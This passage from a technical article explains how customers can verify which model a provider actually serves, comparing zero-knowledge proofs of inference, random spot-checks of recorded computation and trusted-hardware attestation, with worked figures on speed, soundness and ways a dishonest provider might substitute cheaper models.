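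Checking the entries one by one would again cost as much as the original computation. One common method checks them all through a single equation. Let a_1, a_2, … be the values in the provider's record, t_1, t_2, … the table's entries, and m_j the number of times that t_j appears in the record. Then for a random γ,

Σ_i 1/(γ − a_i) = Σ_j m_j/(γ − t_j).

If the record is (2, 3, 2) and the table is (1, 2, 3), the counts are 0, 2 and 1, and both sides equal 2/(γ − 2) + 1/(γ − 3). If the provider adds a 5 to the record, the left side gains a term 1/(γ − 5) that no choice of counts can reproduce, except at a few values of γ. To check pairs (u, v), the protocol merges each pair on both sides into one number u + βv, with a random β. As with the polynomial g, the provider must commit to the record and the counts before it learns β and γ.

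Even multiplication needs a lookup table, because the result must be rounded. An integer version of the model stores 0.5 at scale 2^16 as 32,768. The product of two such numbers has scale 2^32, so the provider must divide it by 2^16 before the next layer. The provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and proves that the product equals 2^16·q + r. A table lookup confirms that r lies between 0 and 65,535. Without that lookup, the provider could choose almost any q and adjust r to make the equation hold.

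For softmax, the provider needs the exponential of each score. A table of every 16-bit score would have 65,536 rows. It takes less computation to write the score as 256u + v, look up the exponentials of 256u and v in two 256-row tables, and multiply them. The provider then adds up the exponentials and proves each division by the total with a quotient and a remainder, as it does for rounding. To show that the reply contains the highest-scoring token, it proves that this token's score minus each other token's score is not negative. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that adds about 200,000 range checks for each position the proof covers.

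### Replacing the live verifier with a hash

So far the verifier has had to be online, because security depends on the verifier drawing random numbers after the provider has sent its messages. A provider with millions of customers can't run this exchange with each of them, and a regulator checking last month's replies would be too late to take part.

The standard solution, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, has the provider compute each random number itself by hashing everything up to that point:

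challenge = H(C, architecture, x, y, nonce, all messages so far)

Changing a message changes the challenge unpredictably, so the provider can't choose a message to suit the challenge. The finished proof contains the provider's messages, so a verifier can recompute the hashes and run the same checks as before at any time, without contacting the provider.

The hash has to cover everything the provider could otherwise change. If it left out y or the commitment C, the provider could learn the challenges first and then look for a value that fits them.

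The transform also lets a cheating provider retry in private, changing a message and hashing again until an attempt succeeds, whereas a live verifier would see each failure. In the field of 97 elements, this might take a few dozen attempts. With an error of 2^−122 per attempt, a provider that can make 2^80 attempts has only about one chance in 2^42 of succeeding, so designers choose the field with such searches in mind. The usual security argument also depends on the hash function being perfectly random, which no real function is.

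### FlashProve's design and speed

The most detailed public measurements for a very large model come from FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the method as a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no live verifier. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the system relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says should keep it secure against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break the binding property of commitments based on elliptic curves.

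The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the specialised sub-networks, so about 17 billion weights are active per token. The developers used a version that a third party had rounded to 4 bits per weight. The weights still take up about 200 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 graphics processor, so FlashProve keeps them in the machine's main memory and sends them to the graphics processor a piece at a time. Razzaq credits the system's speed to this streaming, to proving requests in batches after the replies are complete, and to limiting the work to the active weights.

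Press accounts consistently give a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, but this depends on the batch. The table lists the speeds Razzaq takes from the project's performance guide and the times they imply for 1,024-token requests.

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
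| 64 | 123.31 | 531 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

The guide calls the largest batch unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes. The times roughly fit a fixed 50 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. The proof therefore arrives after the reply, and a provider can either have it ready in about a minute at low efficiency or get close to full throughput by making customers wait nearly four minutes for it.

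A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, although the text is only a few kilobytes. The customer also downloads about 6.5 megabytes once for each commitment. Verification needs no graphics processor and takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Because extra threads help so little, a customer with many proofs can check them faster by giving each its own thread. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a day and checks them all would download almost 19 gigabytes and use about six hours of single-thread time each day.

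Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it. Spread over that many requests, the time is negligible. A single H100 would need more than four years to prove 16 million full-length requests, though a service with 1,000 H100s would need less than two days. The limit may exist because every opening uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Whatever the reason, the limit affects the binding record, because if the provider commits again with new random numbers, the published value changes and customers need evidence that the new commitment contains the same weights as the old one.

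Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times in time per graphics processor across runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The comparison system was vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running the same model at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline is vLLM's time for processing prompts. Writing a reply one token at a time generally uses the hardware less efficiently than reading a prompt of the same length, so the overhead would probably be lower than 72 times if it were measured against the full time needed to produce a long reply.

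Proving every answer would be expensive. At 111 tokens per second, proving a million tokens takes 2.5 hours on one H100, which adds about $7.50 if an H100 costs $3 an hour. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would need about 104 H100s running continuously to prove them all, so a provider would more likely prove a sample.

### One token or the whole reply

A proof about a 1,024-token request may not cover every token in the reply. Ticong reports that in FlashProve's main benchmark, the proof checked one generated token per request, and the rest of the 1,024-token window served as context.

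A proof that covers only the final token of a reply can establish almost nothing about which model wrote the text. Suppose a cheap model writes a 500-token reply. The proof shows that the committed model would have produced the last token given the prompt and the other 499 tokens, but the committed model might never have produced those 499 tokens itself. If the last token is a full stop, almost any competent model would have produced it too.

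Checking every token in the reply seems to add little time. Ticong says that the developers also tested a version that does this and found no measurable difference in speed. This makes sense because the committed model has to process all the earlier tokens before it can score the last one. Checking more positions mainly adds the work of calculating vocabulary scores and proving that the chosen token has the highest score. The published speeds can therefore reasonably be applied to full coverage, but a customer should confirm that the verifier's settings include every position in the reply.

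Other limits are harder to remove. The 1,024-token limit covers both the prompt and the reply, and many real conversations are far longer. The system works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. According to Ticong, the repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plan to build it into its commercial Claude services.

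### What the machine-checked proofs guarantee

A programming error in the verifier could let a false proof through even if the mathematics is right. FlashProve's developers tried to reduce this risk with Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. They stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, and wrote a verifier in it.

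The guarantee applies to that Lean verifier. As Help Net Security explains, Lean establishes that the verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. But the verifier runs slowly, so everyday users are meant to run a separate one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. This is useful evidence against ordinary bugs, but weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't find an unusual input on which they disagree. For an important decision, an auditor could run the same proof through both.

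Lean also can't check whether a theorem matches its intended meaning. If the formal definition of the model left out a layer, a valid proof about that definition would still pass. The developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Their interactive visualizer helps people compare the Lean statements with their intended meaning by hand.

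Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how formalising a different proof system with the help of an AI model uncovered an error in 30 pages of mathematics. The team had overstated one protocol's zero-knowledge property, which held only against a verifier who follows the rules. Lean rejected incorrect proofs, so the model could work on proofs without much supervision. People still had to review the theorem statements, and a page that put the Lean source next to the English versions made this much easier.

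FlashProve's prover has no formal guarantee. This doesn't endanger the customer, because a sound verifier rejects false statements no matter what software produced the proof. The risk is to the provider, because a bug in the prover could put information about secret weights into the proofs. The zero-knowledge theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers the protocol and not the code. Even a correct prover might leak information through its running time. Infobae reports that Anthropic acknowledges this danger and does not address it in the current version.

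### What proving costs in other systems

The published speeds of other provers span several orders of magnitude, partly because their developers measured different things.

In Anthropic's own comparison, a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick, over 5,000 times slower than FlashProve at its usual batch size. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model, according to Infobae, but hasn't published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls its numbers alpha results from a single H100. The company lists two temporary limits, a window of 16,000 tokens and the use of integers for matrix products. If the results hold up, the longer window would matter more for practical use than any gain in speed. Outsiders can't check what the proofs cover until they can run the code.

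| System | Model | Tokens per second | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | 1,024-token window |
| Attestable | Not Maverick | 53 to 77 | Unpublished code |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |

The figure of 150 seconds per token that noze cites for Llama-3 8B on one processor core is too poorly documented to use. It comes from an unreviewed preprint that does not describe its experimental setup.

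The same caution applies to older baselines such as zkLLM, a 2024 system that is now mainly a historical reference point. Its measured time would be higher with a longer input or a slower graphics processor, or if the timing included commitment or file loading as well as the proof. The developers of a newer system could therefore make it look much faster by choosing the least favourable measurement of zkLLM. To compare provers fairly, a reader needs to know the number of tokens, the active weights, the hardware, the steps timed and the positions that the proof covers.

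### A proof is only as informative as its commitment

Suppose Arbor commits to a cheap model, runs it honestly and attaches a valid proof to every reply. All the proofs will pass, because each shows only that the reply follows from the committed weights. The proofs don't show who trained those weights, on what data, how capable the model is, or whether an auditor has ever seen the weights. A valid proof of inference therefore cannot show that the committed weights are those of the large, genuinely trained model that the provider advertises.

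The customer therefore has to take the commitment from the binding record, not from the reply. She also needs evidence that it belongs to the right weights. Arbor's lineage ends at a list of row commitments with scale 2^16, while its servers load a file rounded to 8 bits. The inference prover may need another integer version, with its own commitment in a different field. The binding record would need an extra entry for that commitment, and a measured program or an auditor would have to confirm that Arbor derived the prover's version from the served copy with digest 52fa. Without that link, the lineage proofs and the inference proofs can both be valid and still apply to different models.

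Once the inference proof is linked to the lineage, the lineage supplies the training history that the proof lacks. If the lineage starts from a base model that independent researchers have examined, and each training step stays within declared limits, the customer has good reason to believe that the replies come from a descendant of that model. But if it starts from a secret base model that nobody outside Arbor has tested, it shows only how one unknown set of weights became another. A sound lineage also doesn't prove that the final checkpoint is safe or performs well, which requires separate tests.

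Arbor's hidden instructions also complicate the proof. Arbor places them before the customer's message, and the proof covers the whole sequence of tokens, so the customer can't run the verifier without the instructions. Arbor could publish them. If it wants to keep them secret, it has to treat them as hidden data in the proof and show that they match the settings digest in the binding record, which means proving a hash computation as well. Otherwise Arbor could run the right model with instructions that the auditor never saw, and the proof of inference would still be valid.

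## Matching the proof to the arithmetic used in production

Arbor may be unable to prove most of its replies even if it publishes its hidden instructions and runs the right model, because its servers use floating-point arithmetic and the proof covers an integer version of the calculation.

### Why an honest reply can fail

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the hardware rounds almost every result. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the hardware adds the two ones first, it gets 258. The order of additions varies with the serving software and with how many requests the server handles together, so the same request can produce slightly different scores. Solberg (2026) therefore argues in *Sable*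 that a proof needs a precisely defined integer function and that the server must run it. Integer sums are the same in any order, and rounding happens only where the definition specifies it.

The differences in the scores are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the server scores "large" at 14.02 and "big" at 14.01, but the integer version scores "big" higher. The server writes "large". If the integer version generated its own reply, it would write "big" and choose every later token based on different text, so the two replies could soon have little in common. A prover avoids this drift by running the server's actual reply through the integer version, but it still can't prove that "large" had the highest score. A single such position makes an exact proof of the whole reply impossible.

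FlashProve's integer model often disagrees with ordinary floating-point inference. Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from floating-point inference with the integer model, and none matched its top choice at every position. The developers only scored these replies and didn't run the full cryptographic check. The result fits another of their measurements, which Solberg cites. On two sets of text from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.932^100, or about 1 in 1,100, even at the lower rate. A model's own replies are probably more predictable than Wikipedia text, which would make a full match more likely, but many replies are much longer than 100 tokens.

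Sable, Solberg's own prover, has a larger gap. Its integer function picks the same top token as the original bf16 model at 86.3% of positions on WikiText-2, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher, which means that it gives the actual next token about 8% less probability on average. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to rounding two inputs of the attention calculation to 8 bits. The two systems converted different models, so these figures don't show that FlashProve's conversion is better.

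The integer function can still be almost as capable as the original. On two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion weights each, it scored within 1.6 points of the bf16 version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A customer who only wants similar quality may therefore accept the integer version, but an auditor who tested the original for dangerous behaviour can't rely on these scores, because neither test measures that.

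Random sampling can also cause a mismatch. According to Infobae, FlashProve's proof assumes deterministic decoding, so a reply that the server sampled at random may differ from the one the proof covers, even if the arithmetic is identical.

A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the server uses floating-point numbers. It can also leak information, because whether the two versions agree depends on values inside the model that the proof is supposed to hide. Song calculates that if about one in a million honest replies fails for this reason, a customer who sends a million requests can exploit the failures to break the zero-knowledge guarantee.

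Even if the proof succeeds, the binding record still has to link the integer version to the original checkpoint, because Sable's proof doesn't use that checkpoint. Sable's converter is deterministic, so an auditor who has the checkpoint can rerun it and compare the output with the integer version. Comparing the checkpoint itself with the integer version number by number wouldn't work, because the converter applies a random rotation to the weights.

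### Serving the integer version

The most direct solution is to run the integer version on the production server. Every honest reply then has an exact proof, which can cover more than the choice of tokens. Sable's proof covers the rule for when a reply ends, whereas FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Sable also handles random sampling, using a seed that depends on the customer's nonce so the provider can't keep drawing until it gets a reply it likes.

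This reduces accuracy and requires the provider to use new serving software. Part of the accuracy loss comes from keeping numbers small. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2^31, which makes the prover fast, but a sum that exceeds the prime would wrap around and let a cheating provider prove a wrong result. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2^29, which fits, but with 16-bit numbers it could reach 2^45.

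Sable's current proofs suit only open-weight models because they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, so the likely user is an auditor who checks a few replies.

### Accepting close matches

A provider that wants to keep its floating-point server can ask the verifier to relax the check. FlashProve's optional relaxed policy examines every token in a stored reply but doesn't require each to be the integer model's top choice. Ticong warns that acceptance then depends on the configured limits and doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

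A simple limit on mismatches can fail to catch a substitute. Suppose an honest server disagrees with the integer version at 6.8% of positions, and the verifier allows 100 mismatches in a 1,000-token reply. The honest server averages 68 mismatches and will almost never exceed 100. But a substitute that disagrees at 8% of positions averages 80, so it will pass about 99 times in 100. Lowering the limit to 75 wouldn't fix this, because the honest server would then fail on about one reply in six.

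The substitutes most likely to pass are those closest to the committed model, such as a lower-precision copy or a light fine-tune. A smaller model trained to imitate the committed one might also pass when requests are easy, because most competent models then choose the same words. Before relying on a limit, the verifier should measure how often it lets through substitutes that would save the provider money.

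The provider can also exploit the relaxed check's acceptance of more than one token at some positions. It could let a model that needs less compute draft a reply, then replace only the tokens that would fail. This saves little compute on replies the provider knows it must prove, because it has to run the committed model to find those tokens. However, it can also steer the text by choosing among acceptable tokens. If 50 positions in a reply each have two acceptable tokens, and the choices don't affect one another, more than a quadrillion different replies would pass.

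How much freedom the provider gets depends on the details of the rule. Song compared two ways of allowing for the same rounding error in random sampling, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One accepted an average of 676 tokens per step and the other 2.6.

### Proving random pieces of the real computation

The third approach keeps the floating-point server and proves small pieces of the calculation the server performed. The most developed example is Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, which is separate from FlashProve. It has not been peer reviewed, and the measurements are Song's own.

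1. The provider commits once to the served weights in their real number format, along with the hidden instructions, the sampling rule and limits on rounding error.
2. While the server answers a request, the software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step.
3. When the reply is finished, the provider commits to the whole record.
4. A hash of that commitment and the reply selects random pieces of the calculation, with costly pieces more likely to come up.
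5. For each piece, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, within the rounding limit. For randomly selected tokens, it proves that the choice followed the sampling rule.

Because each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from one piece to the next. A verifier who checked only whole layers would have to allow for every rounding inside them. Song calculated a rigorous limit on that accumulated rounding error for a small model. The limit was typically about 10^88 times larger than the change the layer makes, so any output would have passed.

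The limit for a single piece has to depend on its inputs as well as its result. Subtracting 999 from 1,000 leaves only 1, but that small result can still carry rounding errors from both large numbers. Hardware makers would publish suitable limits, and the provider would commit to them in advance. A public cap has to stop the provider from choosing limits so loose that a calculation that uses less compute would also pass.

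On two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, none of 392,928 honest pieces exceeded the limits. This required changing a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. With the default, the hardware stored some intermediate sums in bf16, and 2,268 of 3,024 rows tested in two of Qwen's matrix products exceeded the limit, by a factor of up to 31, so an honest provider that overlooked the setting would fail. Meeting the limits in a live server reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%.

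Song's first way of counting errors also had a serious loophole. A cheating provider could skip half the layers and record zeros as their inputs and outputs. Because weights multiplied by zero give zero, almost every piece of the computation looked correct. The provider saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as wrong. Song now also counts a piece as wrong if any step that fed it, up to three steps back, contains an error. Under this rule, the same trick makes 98.7% of the computation count as wrong.

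Longer chains of zeros can still go undetected. Song estimates that one such attack could save about 70% of the computation needed to process a prompt, but leaves it out of scope as too exotic. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the reply, so it isn't clear whether a real provider could use it.

### How many pieces to check

Suppose a fraction s of the computation is wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − s, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − s)^k. Since a hash selects the pieces, the provider can also retry in private. If it makes Q attempts, its chance of success is at most Q(1 − s)^k. To keep this below e, the number of checks must satisfy

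k ≥ ln(Q/e) / (−ln(1 − s)).

Song allows for Q = 2^64 attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of a false acceptance to stay below 2^−40. Song assigns half of that chance, e = 2^−41, to unlucky selections and the other half to failures elsewhere in the proof system. This gives Q/e = 2^105, whose natural logarithm is 72.78.

- For s = 0.5, k ≥ 72.78/0.6931 = 105.
- For s = 0.1, k ≥ 72.78/0.10536 = 690.8, which rounds up to 691.

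The provider needs this many checks in each of three pools, which cover input processing, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of those tokens. With a single pool, a long prompt could hide cheating in the reply. If a request has 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 generated ones, generation accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so the provider could use a model that needs less compute for the entire reply and stay far below the threshold.

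| Threshold s | Checks per pool | Checks in all | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Most of the checks defend against retries. If a customer or auditor supplies a random seed after the provider has committed to its record, the provider can't try selections in private. Song's version for this case allows only 2^30 attempts and a false acceptance rate of 2^−20, which reduces the number of checks to 51 per pool, or 153 in all. This requires the customer or auditor to receive and keep the commitment before releasing the seed.

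### What the default threshold allows

The guarantee covers only errors at or above the threshold. At the default of 0.5, the claim the provider proves is still true even if just under half of the computation in a pool is wrong, or just under half of the tokens come from elsewhere. Song warns that a provider could do this on every reply and pass.

The checks are somewhat stricter than the claim, because a single bad piece in the selection makes the proof fail. If 49% of a pool is wrong, one attempt passes all 105 checks with probability of about 2^−102, so even 2^64 attempts would almost certainly all fail. But if 10% is wrong, the probability is 0.9^105, or about 1 in 64,000, so a provider that can retry in private could quickly find a passing selection. A customer who cares about small deviations needs a lower threshold or an outside seed.

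Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of saving money affect almost all of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, sending the request to another model or rounding all the weights to 4 bits caused 100% of the computation to be counted as wrong. Mixing two models token by token to stay under the threshold would require keeping both in memory and could save at most half the cost.

Long conversations are harder to protect. For each new token, attention weighs all the earlier ones, most of which contribute very little. A provider could ignore the least important ones and change the result by less than the rounding limit. With a 32,768-token text, Song found that a cheater who knew the true attention weights in advance could save 52 to 55% of the computation this way. Recording one more number per attention calculation reduced this to 33 to 37%. A real provider would have to guess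 which tokens to ignore, and nobody has measured how much it could save.

### What Song has proved so far

The end-to-end results are for models far smaller than those most commercial endpoints serve. The first row in the table comes from a consumer graphics card and the others from a larger workstation card.

| Model | What the proof covers | Random checks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | A full reply, with hidden instructions and reasoning | 315 | 65 minutes |
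| Qwen3-0.6B, later version | A full reply, with an outside seed | 153 | 9.5 minutes |
| Qwen3-4B | A full reply, but with too few checks | 6 | 4.6 minutes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Parts of some matrix products | 64 tiles | 1.5 seconds, proof only |

Only the Qwen3-0.6B results use the intended number of checks. The first run covered 152 tokens, including the prompt, and traced errors back through only one earlier step instead of three. Proving took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. The later version takes about 100 times as long as generation and produces an 8-megabyte proof, which a processor can check in 11 seconds. This version needs 100 gigabytes of memory for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

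The Qwen3-4B run shows that the software can handle a larger model, but its six checks provide little security. If they are spread evenly over the three pools, a reply with half of one pool wrong would pass one time in four. The Qwen3-30B-A3B test doesn't prove a reply. It reveals the weights it checks, and it doesn't link the inputs to what the server recorded or the outputs to the text the customer received.

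Song used Lean to check parts of the security argument, including the calculation of the number of checks. The link between that argument and the code that builds the proofs remains unchecked, and so does a full zero-knowledge proof for the later version. Independent researchers would need to review both before a provider with secret weights could safely rely on the system.

Unlike the other two approaches, this one doesn't require the provider to convert the model into a separate integer version. The commitment covers the weights in the format the server loads, and a one-time proof shows that the numbers used in later checks match them. For Qwen3-0.6B, this proof took about an hour to produce. Arbor would still have to link the commitment to digest 52fa in its binding record.

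### Opening a few recorded values

A much cheaper method gives up the cryptographic proof of each piece. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to every value that the model computes while it answers a request. The verifier then follows a random path backwards through the model:

1. The verifier picks a random value in the output layer.
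2. The provider reveals that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recalculates the output value and compares it with the revealed one.
4. The verifier picks one of the revealed inputs at random and repeats the check, until the path reaches the customer's request.

The path matters because checking isolated values didn't work well in the experiments. Differences between two models typically appeared only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. A complete path also ends at the request, which the provider can't change.

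The provider only has to hash the recorded values and reveal a few of them. Anchuri and colleagues report that this takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, but produces moderately larger proofs.

The protocol's security depends on the assumption that if two models give substantially different outputs, their internal values also differ in so many places that checking a random path will reveal an inconsistency. Experiments with ResNet-18 image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B support this. The test detected the substitute every time the two models behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed, including one that used gradient descent to search for suitable internal values. But a cleverer forgery might still succeed, so the protocol lacks the soundness of a full proof.

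The guarantee also covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the promised model. It doesn't cover a lower-precision copy or a light fine-tune, which a relaxed token check also tends to miss. Because the provider reveals weights and internal values, the current protocol suits open-weight models, or an auditor who is already allowed to see the weights.

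## Attesting the serving machine with trusted hardware

Hardware attestation gives the customer signed evidence of which software and weights the serving machine is using, rather than a proof of the calculation. The server can use floating-point arithmetic without converting it to integers and, if well configured, runs at nearly its normal speed. But the customer has to trust the companies that make the chips.

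Arbor's customer already asks for a hardware report and checks it for digest 52fa, but the gateway can still send one request in twenty to a smaller model on another machine. To rule that out, Arbor has to tie the report to the connection that carries the replies.

### From source code to a checked connection

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP let a processor run a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the host machine can't read or alter. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends this protection to its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the model's computation. Cai and colleagues describe how to combine the two into an attested endpoint. The procedure below builds on their method and adds a nonce and a signed weight digest, which Imamura proposes in *Attestable Audit* (2026).

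1. Arbor publishes its server's source code with exact build instructions, so that the customer can build an identical binary and calculate the measurement that an honest server should report. Without this step, she learns only that some program with a certain hash is running.
2. Arbor starts the server in a confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes the machine's initial memory, and a technique called measured direct boot extends this launch measurement to the operating system's kernel, its startup files and its command line. In an ordinary virtual machine, Arbor's administrators could change the program in memory after the customer had approved the code.
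3. The customer verifies the reports from the processor and the GPU. She follows each signature back to the chip maker, checks that the maker hasn't revoked the firmware, and compares the launch measurement with her own. If she doesn't check the signatures, Arbor could have written the reports itself. If she skips the GPU's report, the right program may be sending its calculations to a GPU that Arbor can tamper with.
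4. The measured server hashes the weights as it loads them. Otherwise the customer has evidence of the right software running an unknown model.
5. The server puts this digest into the report data, a short field that a program can fill before the processor signs the report. If the digest appears only on a status page, Arbor can type in whatever the customer expects.
6. The server creates a key pair for encrypted connections inside its protected memory and puts the public key into the same report data. If it doesn't, the report can come from one machine and the replies from another.
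7. The customer sends a fresh nonce, which the server also includes. She then checks all the values and confirms that her connection uses the reported key. Without the nonce, Arbor could show her a report from before it changed the weights.

The report data has room for only a few dozen bytes, so the server fills it with a hash of everything the customer needs:

report data = H(nonce, connection key, weight digest, settings digest, GPU report)

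The server sends the five inputs alongside the signed report, and the customer recomputes the hash. The GPU's report is included because a genuine report from another machine's GPU would also have a valid signature. The measured server should confirm that the GPU's report belongs to the GPU it is connected to.

The customer expects weight digest 52fa and settings digest e833, as listed in the binding record. Since the server hashes the settings itself, Arbor can keep its hidden instructions secret, and an auditor who has seen them can still confirm that they are in use. The source code for the measured server also shows cheating that a weight digest alone would miss, such as skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation or returning cached replies. Arbor can't add such shortcuts later without changing the measurement.

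### When another machine sends the answer

Suppose Arbor runs one honest attested server and many cheaper ones, and leaves the connection key out of the report:

1. The customer sends her nonce to Arbor's gateway.
2. The gateway forwards it to the honest server, which returns a report with the nonce and digest 52fa.
3. The gateway passes the report to the customer, and all her checks succeed.
4. She sends her prompt, and the gateway gives it to a cheaper server.

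The customer can detect the trick from the connection key, but not from the signature or the nonce, because the report is genuine and fresh. To set up an encrypted connection, a server must prove that it holds the private key matching the public key in the report. The gateway and the cheaper servers don't have that key, so the customer's software won't send the prompt. Every diverted connection fails this way, even if the gateway diverts only one in twenty.

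A provider's gateway usually decrypts requests to check accounts, count tokens and choose a server. With a bound key, the gateway can only forward the encrypted requests, so the provider has to move tasks that need the text into the attested server. A service with hundreds of servers also has hundreds of keys, so the customer's software must check a new report whenever it reaches a new machine. The servers could instead share one key, with each server giving it only to others whose reports it has verified, but the customer would then also have to trust the code that hands over the key.

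A customer who buys through a reseller has more difficulty verifying the server, because her encrypted connection may end at the reseller. To address this, the attested server can sign each reply, together with a hash of the request, using a key from its report. She can then verify a reply that has passed through several companies. She can also use the signature to prove the reply's origin to an auditor later, which she couldn't do with an encrypted connection alone.

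Key binding also depends on what the attested server does with the prompt. A server could hold the right key but forward the prompt to a cheaper machine and return that machine's reply over the correct connection. All seven steps would succeed, and only someone who read the source code would find the forwarding. Reviewers should therefore check the code for outgoing network connections, remote administration and any way to export the private key.

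The server could also load new weights after producing a report, and the customer's connection would stay open even though her earlier check was out of date. The server code can prevent this by discarding its connection key whenever it loads different weights. Customers then have to reconnect, and the next report will contain the new digest.

Even with correct code, each customer's check covers only her own connections. The provider could send customers who check to attested servers and everyone else to cheaper ones. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, can extend the protection to customers who never look at a hardware report. They still connect to attested machines if every logged certificate for Arbor's address contains a key from a valid report and their software rejects certificates missing from the log.

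### Why the launch measurement misses the weights

A launch measurement covers the virtual machine's memory at startup. Arbor's 34-gigabyte weight file isn't in memory yet, because the server reads it from disk later. Two servers can therefore have identical launch measurements while one runs arbor-large-3 and the other runs a model a tenth of its size. Providers can deal with this in three ways.

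With measured loading, software that the launch measurement already covers hashes the weights and records the result. The server can put the digest in the report data, or it can use a register designed for events after launch. Such a register doesn't allow a program to overwrite its contents. A program can only extend it:

new value = H(old value, digest of the file)

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture logs the hash of each file it measures and extends a register in this way. The customer receives the log, repeats the hashing from the first entry to the last, and compares the result with the signed register. If Arbor deletes the entry for a file it loaded, the values won't match.

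Measured loading lets Arbor switch models without changing the published server. Hashing 34 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about half a minute, and the server does it once per load. But the customer has to trust the loading code to hash the same bytes that it sends to the GPU.

The second way is to use a verified read-only disk. Arbor computes a hash of the whole disk and puts it on the kernel's command line, which measured direct boot includes in the launch measurement. A small program in the startup files then checks the disk against this hash before anything else can use it. With a hash tree, the program can check each block as the server reads it, so startup doesn't have to wait for a check of the whole disk. Cai and colleagues protect the operating system and server program this way, and a provider could store the weights on the same disk.

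The drawback is that any change to the disk changes the launch measurement, so Arbor would have to publish a new reference value for each model. A disk hash also depends on the file system and every other file, so it won't equal 52fa. Someone with access to the weights would have to confirm that the disk contains the file with that digest.

Imamura describes a similar method for containers, which package a program with its supporting files. When the virtual machine starts, the host places the hash of a policy in a dedicated field of the hardware report. The policy lists the digests of the permitted containers, and software inside the machine blocks any others. If a container includes the weights, its digest covers them.

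The third way is to encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to an approved server. A key service requests a hardware report from the server, compares the measurements with an approved list and sends the key if they match. This mainly protects the owner of the weights. For example, a laboratory could rent machines from a cloud company without letting the company copy its model.

It gives the customer much less, because Arbor could encrypt a cheaper model with the same key, and the approved server would decrypt and run it. The customer gains evidence about the weights only if the server also hashes them after decryption, or if she can verify that the key service will release that key only for a file with digest 52fa.

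The three methods work well together. A verified disk can protect the server's software, key release can keep the weights secret from the host, and measured loading can give the customer a digest to compare with the binding record.

### Weights that the customer can't inspect

A customer can hash an open-weight model's published file and look for the same digest in the server's report, but a closed model gives her no file to hash. For closed models, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias and checking that it always goes with the same hash. This would catch a silent update, but not a provider that had served the wrong model from the first day. Arbor's customer can rule that out because the binding record links 52fa to the verified lineage.

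She may also want to know how the model behaves. Imamura proposes running audits inside trusted hardware, so that customers can learn the result without seeing the audited file. For a closed language model, the process would work as follows:

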